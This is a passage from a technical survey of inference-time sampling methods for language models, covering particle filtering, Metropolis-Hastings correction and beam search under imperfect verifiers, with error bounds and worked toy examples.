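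In the Sudoku experiment, the verifier is a rule that scores a partly filled grid 1 if it breaks no constraint and 0 otherwise. Many grids that break no constraint have no solution, so their true value is 0 and the uniform error is infinite. The experiment therefore does not test the theorem. The sampler worked well anyway, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are sufficient for good performance but not necessary.

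## Growing many drafts in parallel: particle filtering

VGB works on one partial answer at a time, so it must make its moves one after another. Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), grows N partial answers, or drafts, in parallel. It never deletes individual steps from a draft, but it can replace a whole draft with a copy of a better one. A language model can extend many drafts at once, so a full answer takes only H rounds.

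### Extend, weigh, resample

The sampler starts with N copies of the empty answer and repeats the following in every round:

1. Extend each draft s by a step z that the base model proposes.
2. Give the extended draft the weight V̂(sz)/V̂(s), the ratio of its new score to its old one.
3. Resample: draw N drafts with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and take these into the next round.

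The sampler scores each finished answer by its exact reward. After the last round, the sampler draws one draft with probability proportional to its weight and returns that draft.

In the two-token problem from the discussion of backtracking, the verifier scores the prefixes 0 and 1 equally, although 11 is invalid, so all drafts have the same weight after the first bit. After the second bit, about half of the drafts that began with 1 have become 11 and get weight 0, while every draft that began with 0 survives. With very many drafts, the survivors are 00, 01 and 10 in equal numbers, which matches the target. With two drafts, if the user repeats runs in which both fail, the sampler returns 10 with probability 0.38 instead of 0.33. The distance from the target is then about 0.05, and it falls to about 0.005 with 32 drafts. Stepwise reweighting has a distance of 0.17 on the same problem.

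Dividing by the old score corrects earlier errors. With the a-biased verifier, a draft whose latest letter is a gets a weight 1.1 times too high, but in the next round the sampler divides its weight by the same inflated score. Stepwise reweighting can't make this correction because it compares only continuations of a single draft, which all have the same old score. For a hundred letters and 32 drafts, a calculation to leading order in 1/N gives 50.1 per cent a's, compared with 52.4 per cent for stepwise reweighting. The distance from the target falls from 0.19 to about 0.01.

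The delayed verifier in the coin-flip problem shows the same effect. Stepwise reweighting doesn't use the verifier's late scores and produces about 50 ones in 100 flips. Particle filtering uses them one round later, when it makes more copies of the drafts that flipped a 1. With 32 drafts, it produces about 72 ones on average, compared with 73 for the target.

### What resampling corrects and what it costs

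Without resampling, the scores of partial answers would have no effect. A draft's total weight would be the product of its H ratios, and every intermediate score cancels in that product, leaving τ(y)/V̂(∅). The sampler would in effect draw N whole answers from the base model and choose one by its reward. In the hundred-letter problem, the chance that any of 32 such answers avoids c is about 8 × 10^-17. With resampling, about a third of the drafts write a c in each round, and copies of the others replace them. The run fails only if all 32 drafts write a c in the same round, which is about as unlikely in any given round as success is without resampling.

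Copying makes the drafts less diverse. In this problem, two drafts in the same round have about a 1 in 21 chance of being copies of the same parent. Two finished drafts therefore have a common ancestor about 21 letters back on average, and more than 99 per cent of pairs inherited their first letter from the same ancestor. A single draft taken from each run still has the right distribution here, because the procedure treats a and b alike. But the 32 drafts within a run are far from independent, so a user who wants varied answers has to run the sampler many times.

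Several refinements limit this loss. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) resamples only when the weights have become too uneven, as measured by the effective sample size. This is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is 32 for 32 equal weights and 1 if a single draft has all the weight. In their tests on mathematics problems, Golowich and colleagues use systematic resampling, which gives each draft nearly its proportional number of copies. If all 32 weights are equal, it keeps every draft exactly once, whereas independent draws would lose 36 per cent of them on average. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) restores variety after resampling by proposing changes to the drafts and accepting or rejecting each change with a test that preserves the intended distribution.

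Applications also often return the best draft instead of a random one. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* returns the draft with the highest weight, which suits its aim of producing one sentence with a given grammatical construction. The guarantees below apply to a random draft.

### How many drafts the bound requires

The analysis by Golowich and colleagues starts from an identity. Multiply V̂(∅) by the average weights of all H rounds and call the result Ŵ. This is the run's own estimate of Z, the base model's average reward. Let ν(y) be the share of the final weight on the complete answer y. Then, for any number of drafts,

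E[Ŵ · ν(y)] = π_ref(y) · τ(y) = Z · π*(y).

If each run were weighted in proportion to its Ŵ, the output would follow the target exactly. A user who takes one answer from one run weights all runs equally, so the output can differ from the target, by a distance of at most E|Ŵ − Z|/(2Z).

To bound this, the proof follows a quantity M_h that equals Z at the start and Ŵ at the end. In between, it is the estimate so far multiplied by the weighted average of V*/V̂ over the current drafts. M_h is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next round is its current value. It moves only because N random drafts represent a distribution imperfectly. The typical size of one move is proportional to 1/√N. It also depends on how much the true value can grow in one step, which C_act limits, and on how well the drafts cover the target, which the χ² divergence measures. Adding up H rounds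 gives

distance ≤ √(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1)/N),

where C_χ² is the largest χ² divergence, over all lengths, of the target from the distribution proportional to π_ref · V̂.

For H = 20, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, the stated bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only with at least 160,000 drafts. Keeping a factor of 1/2 that appears in the proof but not in the stated bound lowers this number to 40,000. With 32 drafts, the stated bound is about 7, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. Twenty steps is not unusually long for an answer. On one set of mathematics problems, answers can have up to 32 steps of 64 tokens each.

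The letter example suggests that much of this gap arises because the bound is loose. For a hundred letters and the a-biased verifier, the bound guarantees a distance of 0.1 only with 1.5 million drafts, while the leading-order calculation gives a distance of about 0.01 with 32 drafts. The error in that calculation falls in proportion to 1/N, but the bound falls only in proportion to 1/√N. Golowich and colleagues leave open which rate is right in general.

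The tail-tolerant version of the bound replaces the χ² divergence with the tail probability Cov_M:

distance ≤ H · √(M · C_act/N) + the sum of Cov_M over all lengths below H.

The tail-tolerant bound helps with verifiers that make rare but extreme errors, such as the one that scores the string of fifty a's 10^30 times too low. This verifier's χ² divergence is so large at one length that the first bound would require about 10^17 drafts, even in a version that adds up the lengths separately. With M = 2, the tail-tolerant bound requires 3 million drafts, and the bad string adds only 9 × 10^-16 to the distance.

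### Why an average-case condition is hard to use

Most earlier analyses of particle filtering assume that the verifier is accurate on every partial answer, and many bound the variance of Ŵ. An example from Golowich and colleagues shows why bounding the variance fails when the verifier is accurate only on average. Every answer has reward 1, so the target is the base model itself. The base model starts on one particular branch with probability 2^-50. On that branch, the verifier's score doubles at every step until it reaches 2^50 at step 50, then halves at every step until it returns to 1. The verifier is exact everywhere else.

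The χ² divergence never exceeds 1, because the branch is rare enough to offset its inflated scores. But if one of the N drafts in a run starts on the branch, the estimate halfway through is enormous. Such runs almost never happen, yet they raise the variance of the estimate at that point to at least about 10^15/N. The proof avoids this problem by bounding the average size of the error instead of the average of its square, because very rare runs add little to it.

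Zhu and Lu start from one-step error. With their limits of L on the change in score per step and ε on the one-step error, a distance of δ requires at most

N = L⁶ · H · (1+ε)^(6(H−1))/(2δ)

drafts. If ε is of order 1/H, the exponential factor is bounded by a constant, and the total running time is of order L⁶ · H²/δ.

For H = 20, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, Zhu and Lu's bound requires 6,400 drafts with an exact verifier, about 20,000 for ε = 0.01 and 1.7 million for ε = 0.05. The bound of Golowich and colleagues requires 80,000 with an exact verifier and C_act = 2. The difference widens when the user wants more accuracy, because Zhu and Lu's bound grows with 1/δ and the other with 1/δ². However, Zhu and Lu's bound also grows with L⁶, so at L = 10 it requires 100 million drafts even with an exact verifier. Rare errors also count in full, because the one-step condition has no averaging. For the verifier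 with the rare branch, ε is 1 and the bound is astronomically large, although the branch hardly affects the output.

### Discarding whole runs

The identity for Ŵ also suggests how to remove the remaining bias. The sampler finishes a run, accepts its answer with a probability proportional to Ŵ, and otherwise starts a new run. Accepted answers would follow the target exactly if probabilities could exceed 1. Golowich and colleagues use the acceptance probability

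Ŵ/(2(1+ε_V) · V̂(∅)),

capped at 1. Under a uniform error bound, the cap matters only when Ŵ is more than twice Z, and a moderate number of drafts makes this very unlikely. A distance of δ requires

N of order H · (1+ε_V)⁴ · C_act² · log((1+ε_V)H/δ).

The error therefore falls exponentially in N. For 100 steps, C_act = 1.5, ε_V = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 3,000 drafts, multiplied by a constant it does not specify. The plain bound requires 150 million drafts for the same accuracy. Because a run can be rejected, a user needs up to about 2(1+ε_V)² runs on average, or 2.4 here. The user also has to know a bound on ε_V in advance.

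### Drafts that interfere with each other

With an exact verifier, stepwise reweighting needs only one draft, but plain particle filtering is inaccurate unless the number of drafts, N, is large. Golowich and colleagues show this with a base model that generates each bit with a fair coin flip and a reward that doubles with every 1. Under the target distribution, each bit is 1 with probability 2/3.

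Suppose there are 32 drafts and 16 of them flip a 1. Each of those 16 has twice the weight of each other draft, so together they hold 32/48 of the total weight, or 2/3. If 20 drafts flip a 1, their share is 40/52, or 0.77. If 12 do, it is 24/44, or 0.55. These last two cases are equally likely, and their shares average 0.657, slightly less than 2/3. The average would be right if each case counted in proportion to its total weight, 52 or 44, as the identity for Ŵ requires. But the sampler rescales the weights to sum to 1 in every round, which discards the totals.

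The output bits are independent, and with N drafts each is 1 with probability about 2/3 − 0.15/N. With a single draft, the sampler has no alternatives to choose from, so it returns the base model's output. With 32 drafts, the probability is 0.662, and the distance from the target is 0.04 for 100 bits but 0.38 for 10,000, because small biases at every step add up. In general, the distance is at least of order √H/N, so plain particle filtering needs on the order of √H drafts to stay close to the target, however good the verifier is.

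A modified version, SMC with rejection sampling (SMC-RS), removes the interference. To fill each of the N places in the next round, it picks a current draft s at random, extends it by a step z from the base model, and accepts the result with probability V̂(sz)/(η · V̂(s)). After a rejection, it picks a draft again. The number η has to be at least the largest factor by which a score can grow in one step, and each place takes about η proposals. Whether the sampler accepts a draft no longer depends on what the other drafts do. With N = 1, the procedure is stepwise reweighting. Its guarantee is

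distance ≤ (1/√N) · the sum of √χ² over all lengths,

which is 0 for an exact verifier. With the a-biased verifier and 100 letters, the χ² divergence is 0.0023 at each length before the last. A distance of 0.1 therefore requires about 2,200 drafts instead of 1.5 million. At η = 1.65, this costs about 370,000 letters in total, compared with 150 million.

If each draft has only a few possible next steps, the sampler can compute the average score one step ahead and use it to set how many copies each draft gets. Combined with discarding whole runs, this method needs on the order of H · (1+ε_V)² · ε_V² drafts, up to logarithmic factors. Stepwise reweighting, which uses a single draft, has a distance bound of about ½ · √H · ε_V when ε_V is small. Extra drafts therefore become necessary at about the point where a single draft stops being reliable.

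### The limit for methods that do not look ahead

All these versions choose the drafts for round h from scores of drafts with at most h steps. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic and prove that no fixed number of drafts is enough for them once the verifier has constant-factor errors. Their theorem allows C_act = 2 and scores that are wrong by a factor of up to e³, about 20. A myopic method with at most

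log H/(4 log log H)

drafts then fails on some problem when H is large enough. There is a set of answers with at least half of the target's probability that the method produces with probability below H^(−1/5). The lower bound allows the method unlimited computation, including a look at the score of every partial answer of the current length.

The construction builds on the delayed verifier. With one draft, the method must choose each bit before any score depends on it, so it picks the favoured bit only half the time. For N drafts, the proof divides the answer into blocks. The first bit of each block doesn't affect the scores until the block ends, and the steps in between contain a problem on which N−1 drafts already fail. If all N drafts choose the same first bit, that choice is a blind guess. If they split, each branch has at most N−1 drafts, too few for the problem inside the block. The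 errors add up over many blocks, while the proof keeps each bit's influence small enough that the scores stay within the allowed range.

The theorem is asymptotic. At H = one million, the formula gives about 1.3 drafts, and it reaches 2 only at about 2 × 10^11 steps, so it does not settle whether 32 drafts are enough for an answer of practical length. The theorem matters mainly for theory, because it shows that constant-factor errors affect myopic methods in a way that some form of lookahead might avoid. The best upper bounds, however, grow polynomially in H, so the number of drafts a myopic method needs is unknown.

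### Particle filtering compared with backtracking

VGB can return to an early step after seeing later scores, so it is not myopic. The table compares the proven bounds for the two approaches, omitting logarithmic factors in H and the dependence on ε_V and C_act.

| Procedure | Verifier error | Total steps | Steps that must follow one another | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGB | Uniform | H³, or H² with longer waits at leaves | The same as the total | Distance δ, at a cost that grows with log(1/δ) |
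| SMC, discarding whole runs | Uniform | H² | H per run | Distance δ, at a cost that grows with a power of log(1/δ) |
| VGB | Average-case | H⁵/δ⁴ | The same as the total | Coverage of most of the target's answers |
| Plain SMC | Average-case | H³/δ² | H | Distance δ |

Under a uniform error bound, particle filtering and VGB do similar total work, and the main advantage of particle filtering is that it runs in parallel, given enough memory for all N drafts. Its advantage is larger under an average-case bound. Such a bound also limits the χ² divergence, so plain SMC comes close to the target in total variation distance, whereas VGB's theorem guarantees only coverage. The steps in particle filtering can also be blocks of tokens, to which VGB's theorem does not apply. However, VGB's theorem does not need an exact final reward, unlike the guarantee for particle filtering.

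With an exact final reward, VGB also has a distance guarantee, by the direct calculation in the discussion of backtracking. For H = 100, ε_V = 0.05 and a distance of 0.1, this guarantee requires 1.2 billion sequential moves. With C_act = 1.5, plain SMC needs about 1.65 million drafts, or 165 million steps over 100 rounds.

The two methods are more closely related than they appear. Golowich and colleagues define a variant of particle filtering, SMC-IND, in which each draft has a random number of children that does not depend on the other drafts. For a draft s, the sampler repeatedly flips a biased coin until it lands on "stop". The probability of "stop" on each flip is the probability that VGB deletes a step, given that it moves from s. After each flip that does not land on "stop", the sampler adds a child, choosing the new step as stepwise reweighting would.

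VGB does the same thing one branch at a time, whereas SMC-IND works one length at a time. Each time the walk arrives at s from above, it explores some number of continuations, returning to s after each, and then deletes the last step of s. The number of continuations has the same distribution as the number of children in SMC-IND. The proof adds an extra position above the empty answer so that the walk can leave the root in the same way. It then uses the same random choices for both methods, so that SMC-IND with N starting copies and N excursions of VGB from that extra position produce identical partial answers.

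The factors of H come from the number of children each draft has. A draft has m(s)/V̂(s) children on average, where m(s) is the average score one step later. This ratio is also the expected weight of the draft's extension in plain SMC. With an exact verifier, a draft has one child on average, and the chance that a single starting copy has any descendants after H rounds is only 1/(H+1). SMC-IND therefore needs about H starting copies to have a good chance of producing a finished answer. Each copy leads to H further drafts on average, so the total is about H². VGB's random walk between the root and the leaves takes the same amount of work. Plain SMC fixes the number of drafts in each round, which prevents extinction but causes the interference described above.

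The connection suggests a way to run VGB in parallel, but Golowich and colleagues say it is unclear how generally this would be efficient.

### Better scores and better proposals

A developer can reduce two quantities in the bound, the χ² divergence and the step-level coverage. Work on twisted SMC addresses both. A twist is a function that scores partial answers, as V̂ does here. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026), a paper on masked diffusion models, explains that when the only reward comes at the end, ordinary SMC has no guidance until then, and twists bring information about the reward into the earlier steps.

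Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024 and trained the twists with a method called contrastive twist learning. As Zhu and Lu describe it, the training minimizes the sum over all lengths of

KL(π*_h ‖ π̂_h),

the KL divergence of the target's first h steps from the distribution proportional to π_ref · V̂. The training raises the scores of partial answers from the target and lowers those of partial answers from π̂_h. Samples from the target are not available at the start, so the method estimates them with importance sampling or SMC. Other methods train the scores to agree with the average one step later. This reduces the one-step error in Zhu and Lu's bound instead.

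A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee a low χ² divergence. The verifier that scores fifty a's 10^30 times too low has a χ² divergence of 9 × 10^14 at that length, but its KL divergence is about 6 × 10^-14, which is too small to distinguish from zero in training. The tail-tolerant bound fits this kind of training better, because a small KL divergence keeps the tail probabilities small.

Step-level coverage depends on the distribution that new steps are drawn from. The sampler can draw them from another distribution q, called a proposal, if it multiplies each weight by π_ref(z | s)/q(z | s). If q is proportional to π_ref · V̂, each draft takes its next step by stepwise reweighting, and the weight is m(s)/V̂(s) whichever step the draft takes. These weights are the inverse of the factors V̂/m through which the errors of stepwise reweighting accumulate. If the verifier is exact, there are no errors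 to correct and all weights are equal. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same property for diffusion models and learns its twists in repeated rounds to get closer to it.

Such a proposal requires more computation at each step. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that every token takes one pass through the language model and one through the twist. If each step generated a block of tokens, the sampler would have to approximate the proposal by drawing several candidates.

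Computing the scores can also be slow. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) starts from a sampler that estimates the twist by completing each partial answer several times and averaging exp(r/β). More completions give better estimates and higher rewards, but each estimate takes proportionally longer. The paper therefore trains a network to predict the twist in one pass. This makes scoring fast enough to use at every step, but the sampler again needs the extra drafts to correct the errors of a learned verifier.

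## Accepting or rejecting whole drafts: Metropolis-Hastings correction

Metropolis-Hastings correction accepts or rejects complete drafts, unlike particle filtering, which compares partial drafts with each other as they are generated. Stepwise reweighting generates each new draft, with its usual bias, and the sampler either replaces its current draft with the new one or discards the new one. After enough of these decisions, the current draft approximately follows the target distribution.

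### The rule and the ratio

The rule dates from 1953 and works for any target whose probabilities the sampler can compute up to a common factor. Let x be the current answer and q(x → y) the probability of proposing y from x. The sampler accepts y with probability

min(1, π*(y) · q(y → x) / (π*(x) · q(x → y)))

and otherwise keeps x. Suppose that x follows the target. The probability of being at x and then moving to y is π*(x) · q(x → y) times the acceptance probability, which equals the smaller of π*(x) · q(x → y) and π*(y) · q(y → x). Exchanging x and y leaves this unchanged, so equal probability flows in both directions and the target is stationary, as in VGB's walk. The unknown constant Z cancels from the ratio.

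Zhu and Lu use a fresh draft from stepwise reweighting as the proposal, so q(x → y) is π_step(y) whatever x is. The product formula for stepwise reweighting gives

π_step(y) = π_ref(y) · τ(y)/R(y), with R(y) = m(∅) · [m(s_1)/V̂(s_1)] · … · [m(s_(H−1))/V̂(s_(H−1))],

where s_h is the first h steps of y and m(s) is the verifier's average score one step after s. Since π*(y) = π_ref(y) · τ(y)/Z, the ratio π*(y)/π_step(y) is R(y)/Z. The acceptance probability is therefore

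min(1, R(new)/R(current)).

The base model's probabilities cancel, and the reward enters only through the last step of each draft. The sampler needs the scores along each draft and the averages m(s). A large R marks an answer that stepwise reweighting produces too rarely, and the sampler keeps such an answer longer.

In the two-token problem, the verifier scores the prefixes 0 and 1 equally although 11 is invalid. R is therefore 1 for 00 and 01 and 1/2 for 10. The sampler always accepts a move away from 10 but accepts a move from 00 or 01 to 10 only half the time. Stepwise reweighting outputs 10 with probability 0.5. One correction lowers this probability to 0.375 and a second lowers it to 0.344. Each correction divides the distance from its target value of 1/3 by four.

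### When the averages are only estimates

If steps are blocks of text, the sampler can't compute m(s) exactly. Zhu and Lu's algorithm draws a pool of M candidate blocks from the base model at each step, scores them, and picks one with probability proportional to its score. It uses the pool's average score in place of m(s) when it computes R.

The noise in the estimated ratio doesn't bias the result here, although it normally would. The proof treats the complete record of a run, including the candidates the sampler didn't pick, as the thing being accepted or rejected. The probability of sampling a record is the base model's probability of all its candidates, multiplied at each step by the chosen candidate's score divided by M times the pool's average score. The target for records starts from the same base-model probability, but multiplies it by 1/M at each step, since each candidate in a pool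 is equally likely to be the chosen one, and by the final reward τ(y). The target divided by the sampling probability is proportional to the estimated R. Summing the target over all unchosen candidates leaves π_ref(y) · τ(y), so the target for answers is still exactly stationary for any pool size. With M = 1, the draft comes straight from the base model and the estimated R is just τ(y).

Zhu and Lu also analyse a version that picks each block by rejection sampling and estimates m(s) separately. The errors in its acceptance ratio add up over the steps, and the number of corrections no longer determines the accuracy in the same way.

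### Geometric convergence for small one-step errors

Let w be the largest value of π*(y)/π_step(y). Whatever the current draft is, the sampler accepts a proposed draft y with probability at least π*(y)/(π_step(y) · w). It therefore proposes and accepts y with probability at least π*(y)/w. Each correction has at least a 1/w chance of replacing the current draft with an exact draw from the target, so it multiplies the distance from the target by at most 1 − 1/w.

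If the one-step error is at most ε, each ratio m/V̂ in R lies between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε. Z is the average of R over drafts, so

w ≤ (1+ε)^(2(H−1)).

For ε = 1/H, this is below e², about 7.4. With 100 steps and ε = 0.01, 31 corrections are enough for a distance of 0.01, and another 31 bring it to 0.0001.

This calculation uses exact averages. Zhu and Lu's theorem covers estimated ones, under the assumption that ε is of order 1/H and that scores change by at most a factor of L per step. With probability at least 1−p, all the pool averages are accurate, and given that they are, the output is within δ of the target after a total time of

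Õ(L · H³ · log(1/p) · log(1/δ)).

The number of corrections contributes only a factor of log(1/δ). Each draft has H steps, and the remaining factor of L · H² is the pool size. A pool of this size keeps the relative error of every average to about 1/H, so the errors can't add up to more than a constant factor, even if they are all in the same direction.

Smaller pools may often be enough, because sampling errors in different pools tend to cancel. In the hundred-letter problem with an exact verifier, a normal approximation predicts that the sampler accepts about 96 per cent of drafts with pools of 10,000 and about 38 per cent with pools of 32. Each draft requires sampling a million letters with the larger pools and 3,200 with the smaller ones.

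### When corrections stop working

The bound on w grows exponentially once ε is well above 1/H, and some verifiers reach it. The example below again uses the verifier for which V̂/m is 1+ε at every partial answer that begins with 0 and 1/(1+ε) at every one that begins with 1, with a target that begins with each bit half the time. These are the results for H = 100 with exact averages.

| One-step error, ε | Drafts that begin with 1 | Corrections for a distance of 0.01 |
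|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 8 | 13 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 51 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 15,700 | 31,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 160 million | 310 million |

At ε = 0.05, the sampler typically starts with an answer that begins with 0. Nearly every new draft also begins with 0 and has the same R, so the sampler accepts it. The distance from the target therefore stays close to 0.5. When a draft that begins with 1 appears, the sampler accepts it, and then accepts one that begins with 0 only once in about 15,700 proposals. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that the sampler has converged.

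Errors that largely average out cause the same trouble, but at greater lengths. With the a-biased verifier, R is proportional to 1.1^(−k), where k is the number of a's before the last letter. Once the sampler has converged, it accepts about 74 per cent of drafts at 100 letters, 29 per cent at 1,000 and 0.08 per cent at 10,000. At 100 letters, a single correction lowers the distance from 0.19 to about 0.07. At 100,000 letters, drafts with as many a's as b's are too rare for any feasible number of corrections to compensate.

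Backtracking works in polynomial time with this verifier because it can delete a few letters at a time, whereas a whole-draft sampler must keep drawing drafts until one is entirely correct.

### Cost and required knowledge

Zhu and Lu compare the three corrected procedures for one-step errors of order 1/H, which is the range where whole-draft correction does well.

| Procedure | Time to reach distance δ |
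|---|---|
| Stepwise reweighting with Metropolis-Hastings correction | Õ(L · H³ · log(1/p) · log(1/δ)) |
| Plain particle filtering | O(L⁶ · H²/δ) |
| VGB | Õ(L · H³ · log(1/p) · log(1/δ)) |

Without constants and hidden logarithms, the first two formulas give similar values for H = 100, L = 2 and p = δ = 0.01. At p = δ = 0.0001, the particle filtering formula gives a value nearly 40 times larger than the other. The VGB entry is for the original walk, without longer waits at the leaves.

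VGB's rejection step needs an upper bound on L(1+ε) in advance. Zhu and Lu list the lack of this requirement as an advantage of their method. A pool that is too small slows convergence without changing the distribution the sampler converges to. The advantage is limited, though, because a user who doesn't know L and ε can't tell how large a pool and how many corrections the guarantee requires. Metropolis-Hastings correction also avoids the error bound that the particle filter needs when it discards whole runs, because it compares two weights instead of turning one into a probability.

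Unlike VGB's moves, the proposals don't depend on the current answer, so a user can generate them all in parallel and then accept or reject each one. Zhu and Lu's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how the method performs on a language model with a trained verifier.

### Drafts that always obey a grammar

Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, tested a sampler of this kind on a language model, with a grammar in place of a learned verifier. The target is the base model's distribution conditioned on the output being grammatical. To propose a new draft, the sampler cuts the current one at some position and rewrites the rest using locally constrained decoding. One variant picks the cut uniformly at random, another favours positions where the model is uncertain ("Priority"), and a third always rewrites the whole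 draft ("Restart").

They prove that every output is grammatical and that the distance from the target never increases and tends to 0, as long as the sampler sometimes restarts from the beginning. They give no rate of convergence, but the argument above supplies one for Restart. In that case, R is the product, over all positions, of the base model's probability of choosing a permitted token. R is at most 1, so w is at most 1/Z, where Z is the base model's chance of writing a grammatical answer. On a task of writing test scripts for the database program SQLite, 2 of 500 unconstrained answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were grammatical. If Z equals that fraction, 0.004, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 takes about 1,150 corrections. The experiments used at most 10 corrections, for which the bound on the distance is 0.96.

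On 36 smaller tasks, ten corrections reduced an estimate of the KL divergence by a factor of 5.1 on average for Restart, 2.4 for Priority and 2.1 for uniform cuts. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also gave 100 SQLite scripts from each sampler to a fuzzer, a program that mutates test inputs in search of bugs. After an hour, the fuzzer had reached 33.7 per cent of the code's branches with Priority's scripts and 28.3 per cent with uncorrected ones. Restart came closest to the target distribution but reached slightly fewer branches than Priority. All these results come from one model, and the fuzzing covered only two programs.

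### The model's own probabilities as the score

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses no verifier. Its target is proportional to π_ref(y)^α, which corresponds to the reward τ(y) = π_ref(y)^(α−1). With α = 4, an answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature is the familiar way to sharpen a model's output. It raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales. This is stepwise reweighting with the score V̂(s) = π_ref(s)^(α−1), and it doesn't sample from the target. In an example by Karan and Du, rescaled here so that the probabilities sum to 1, the base model writes *ab* with probability 4/9 and *ba* and *bb* with probability 5/18 each. For α = 2, the target begins with *a* 56 per cent of the time, because *ab* is the most likely answer. Low-temperature sampling begins with *a* only 39 per cent of the time,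 because it adds the probabilities of *b*'s two continuations before squaring.

Their sampler corrects this with Metropolis-Hastings steps. Each step cuts the draft at a random position, rewrites the rest at low temperature, and accepts or rejects the new draft. The sampler builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten such steps after each new block. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this took about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 per cent of the problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0 per cent at low temperature and 74.8 per cent with the corrections. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, it solved 78.5 per cent. On the programming problems of HumanEval, the corrected sampler solved 57.3 per cent and the trained model 53.7 per cent. Most of the gain over the base model on both sets came from the lower temperature, and the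 corrections added about six points.

Only convergence in the limit has been proven, and Karan and Du warn that it may take exponentially many steps. Zhu and Lu's guarantee doesn't apply because the one-step error is far too large. For α = 4, V̂/m is 8 wherever the base model splits its probability equally between two tokens, so R can vary by a factor of a billion between two complete drafts that differ by ten such choices. Rewriting only the end of a draft helps because the factors before the cut are the same for both versions and cancel.

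*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that uniform cuts waste computation on text where the next token is nearly certain. Its approximate sampler concentrates changes near the uncertain tokens, where the target differs most from the base model. None of these papers proves that rewriting part of a draft converges in polynomial time.

### A stronger guarantee for diffusion models

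The strongest result for whole-draft correction concerns diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a sequence of robot actions through many small Gaussian steps. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of pool and the same weight R, but chooses the candidates' random noises so that they sum to zero. With two candidates, the noises are opposites, so if one raises the value slightly, the other lowers it by almost the same amount and the pool average barely changes. For a step of size h, the relative variance of the average is of order h², compared with h for independent candidates.

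Zhu and colleagues prove that the distance from the target falls faster than any inverse power of the number of corrections, with constants that don't grow with the number of steps. They also construct an example in which a particle filter with N drafts and n steps has error proportional to n/N, so it needs more drafts to keep the same error over more steps.

On a simulated robot, 31 corrections reduced the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of action scores and a numerical reference. The gap fell from 0.217 to 0.031 for the mildest of three targets and from 0.404 to 0.113 for the most demanding one. Larger pools didn't consistently help, as one would expect if the remaining error comes from the value estimates.

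The weight R and the accept-or-reject step carry over to language models unchanged, but the guarantee doesn't. It assumes Gaussian steps and values that vary smoothly between two positive limits, so smaller steps change the value less. Tokens don't come in opposite pairs as Gaussian steps do, and a single token can turn a correct proof into a wrong one. Adding steps to a diffusion model divides the same process more finely, whereas adding steps to a text creates new places for the verifier to be wrong. For language models, the only proven rate for a learned verifier is still Zhu and Lu's, with its one-step error of order 1/H.

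## Searching for one good answer

Stepwise reweighting, backtracking, particle filtering and Metropolis-Hastings correction are all designed to sample from the target distribution. A user who needs only one good answer can instead run a search that devotes all its compute to the partial answers with the best scores.

### Keeping only the highest scores

Beam search keeps W partial answers of equal length. In each round, it extends each one by every possible next step, or by a few steps sampled from the base model if there are too many to try. It then scores the results and keeps the W highest. At the end, it returns the finished answer with the highest score. Greedy decoding is beam search with W = 1. Beam search always drops a partial answer if W others score higher, whereas particle filtering gives one with a slightly lower score a good chance of surviving.

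Whether search finds a good answer depends on what the score measures. If a partial answer's score is the reward of its best possible completion, even greedy decoding finds the best answer, because the best next step always has the highest score. But such scores are hard to obtain. The true value V*, an average over the base model's completions, is easier to estimate from samples, but Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem in which beam search fails even with the exact V*.

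In this problem, the base model generates H bits by fair coin flips. For H = 100, the rewards are:

- 1 if the first bit is 0 and the last fifty bits are all 0;
- 2^-49 if the first bit is 1;
- 0 otherwise.

A partial answer of up to fifty bits that begins with 0 has the value 2^-50, the chance that the last fifty bits are all 0. One that begins with 1 always receives a reward of 2^-49, so its value is twice as high. Greedy decoding therefore starts with a 1 and ends with a reward of about 2 × 10^-15. A wider beam only delays the mistake. At fifty bits, 2^49 partial answers begin with 1, and all of them score higher than any that begins with 0. They fill the beam unless its width W is greater than 2^49, or about 6 × 10^14.

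Stepwise reweighting with the same scores picks 0 as the first bit a third of the time. When it does, it makes no mistakes in the last fifty bits, because a 1 there has value 0. Its expected reward is therefore at least 1/3, and ten runs include an answer with reward 1 about 98 per cent of the time.

Beam search fails here because it ranks partial answers by V*, the average value of their completions under the base model, rather than by the value of their best completion. After a 0, this average is tiny because the base model almost never finds the good completions by itself. A procedure that keeps using the verifier finds them easily, but V* doesn't account for this later guidance.

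The example also works with larger rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, where τ = exp(r/β) and β is about 0.0147. The target's average reward is about 2/3, while beam search always gets 1/2 unless its width is exponential in H. As β falls, β log V* approaches the reward of the best completion, and in this example greedy decoding succeeds whenever β is below 0.0144. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search gets a higher reward than sampling on other problems.

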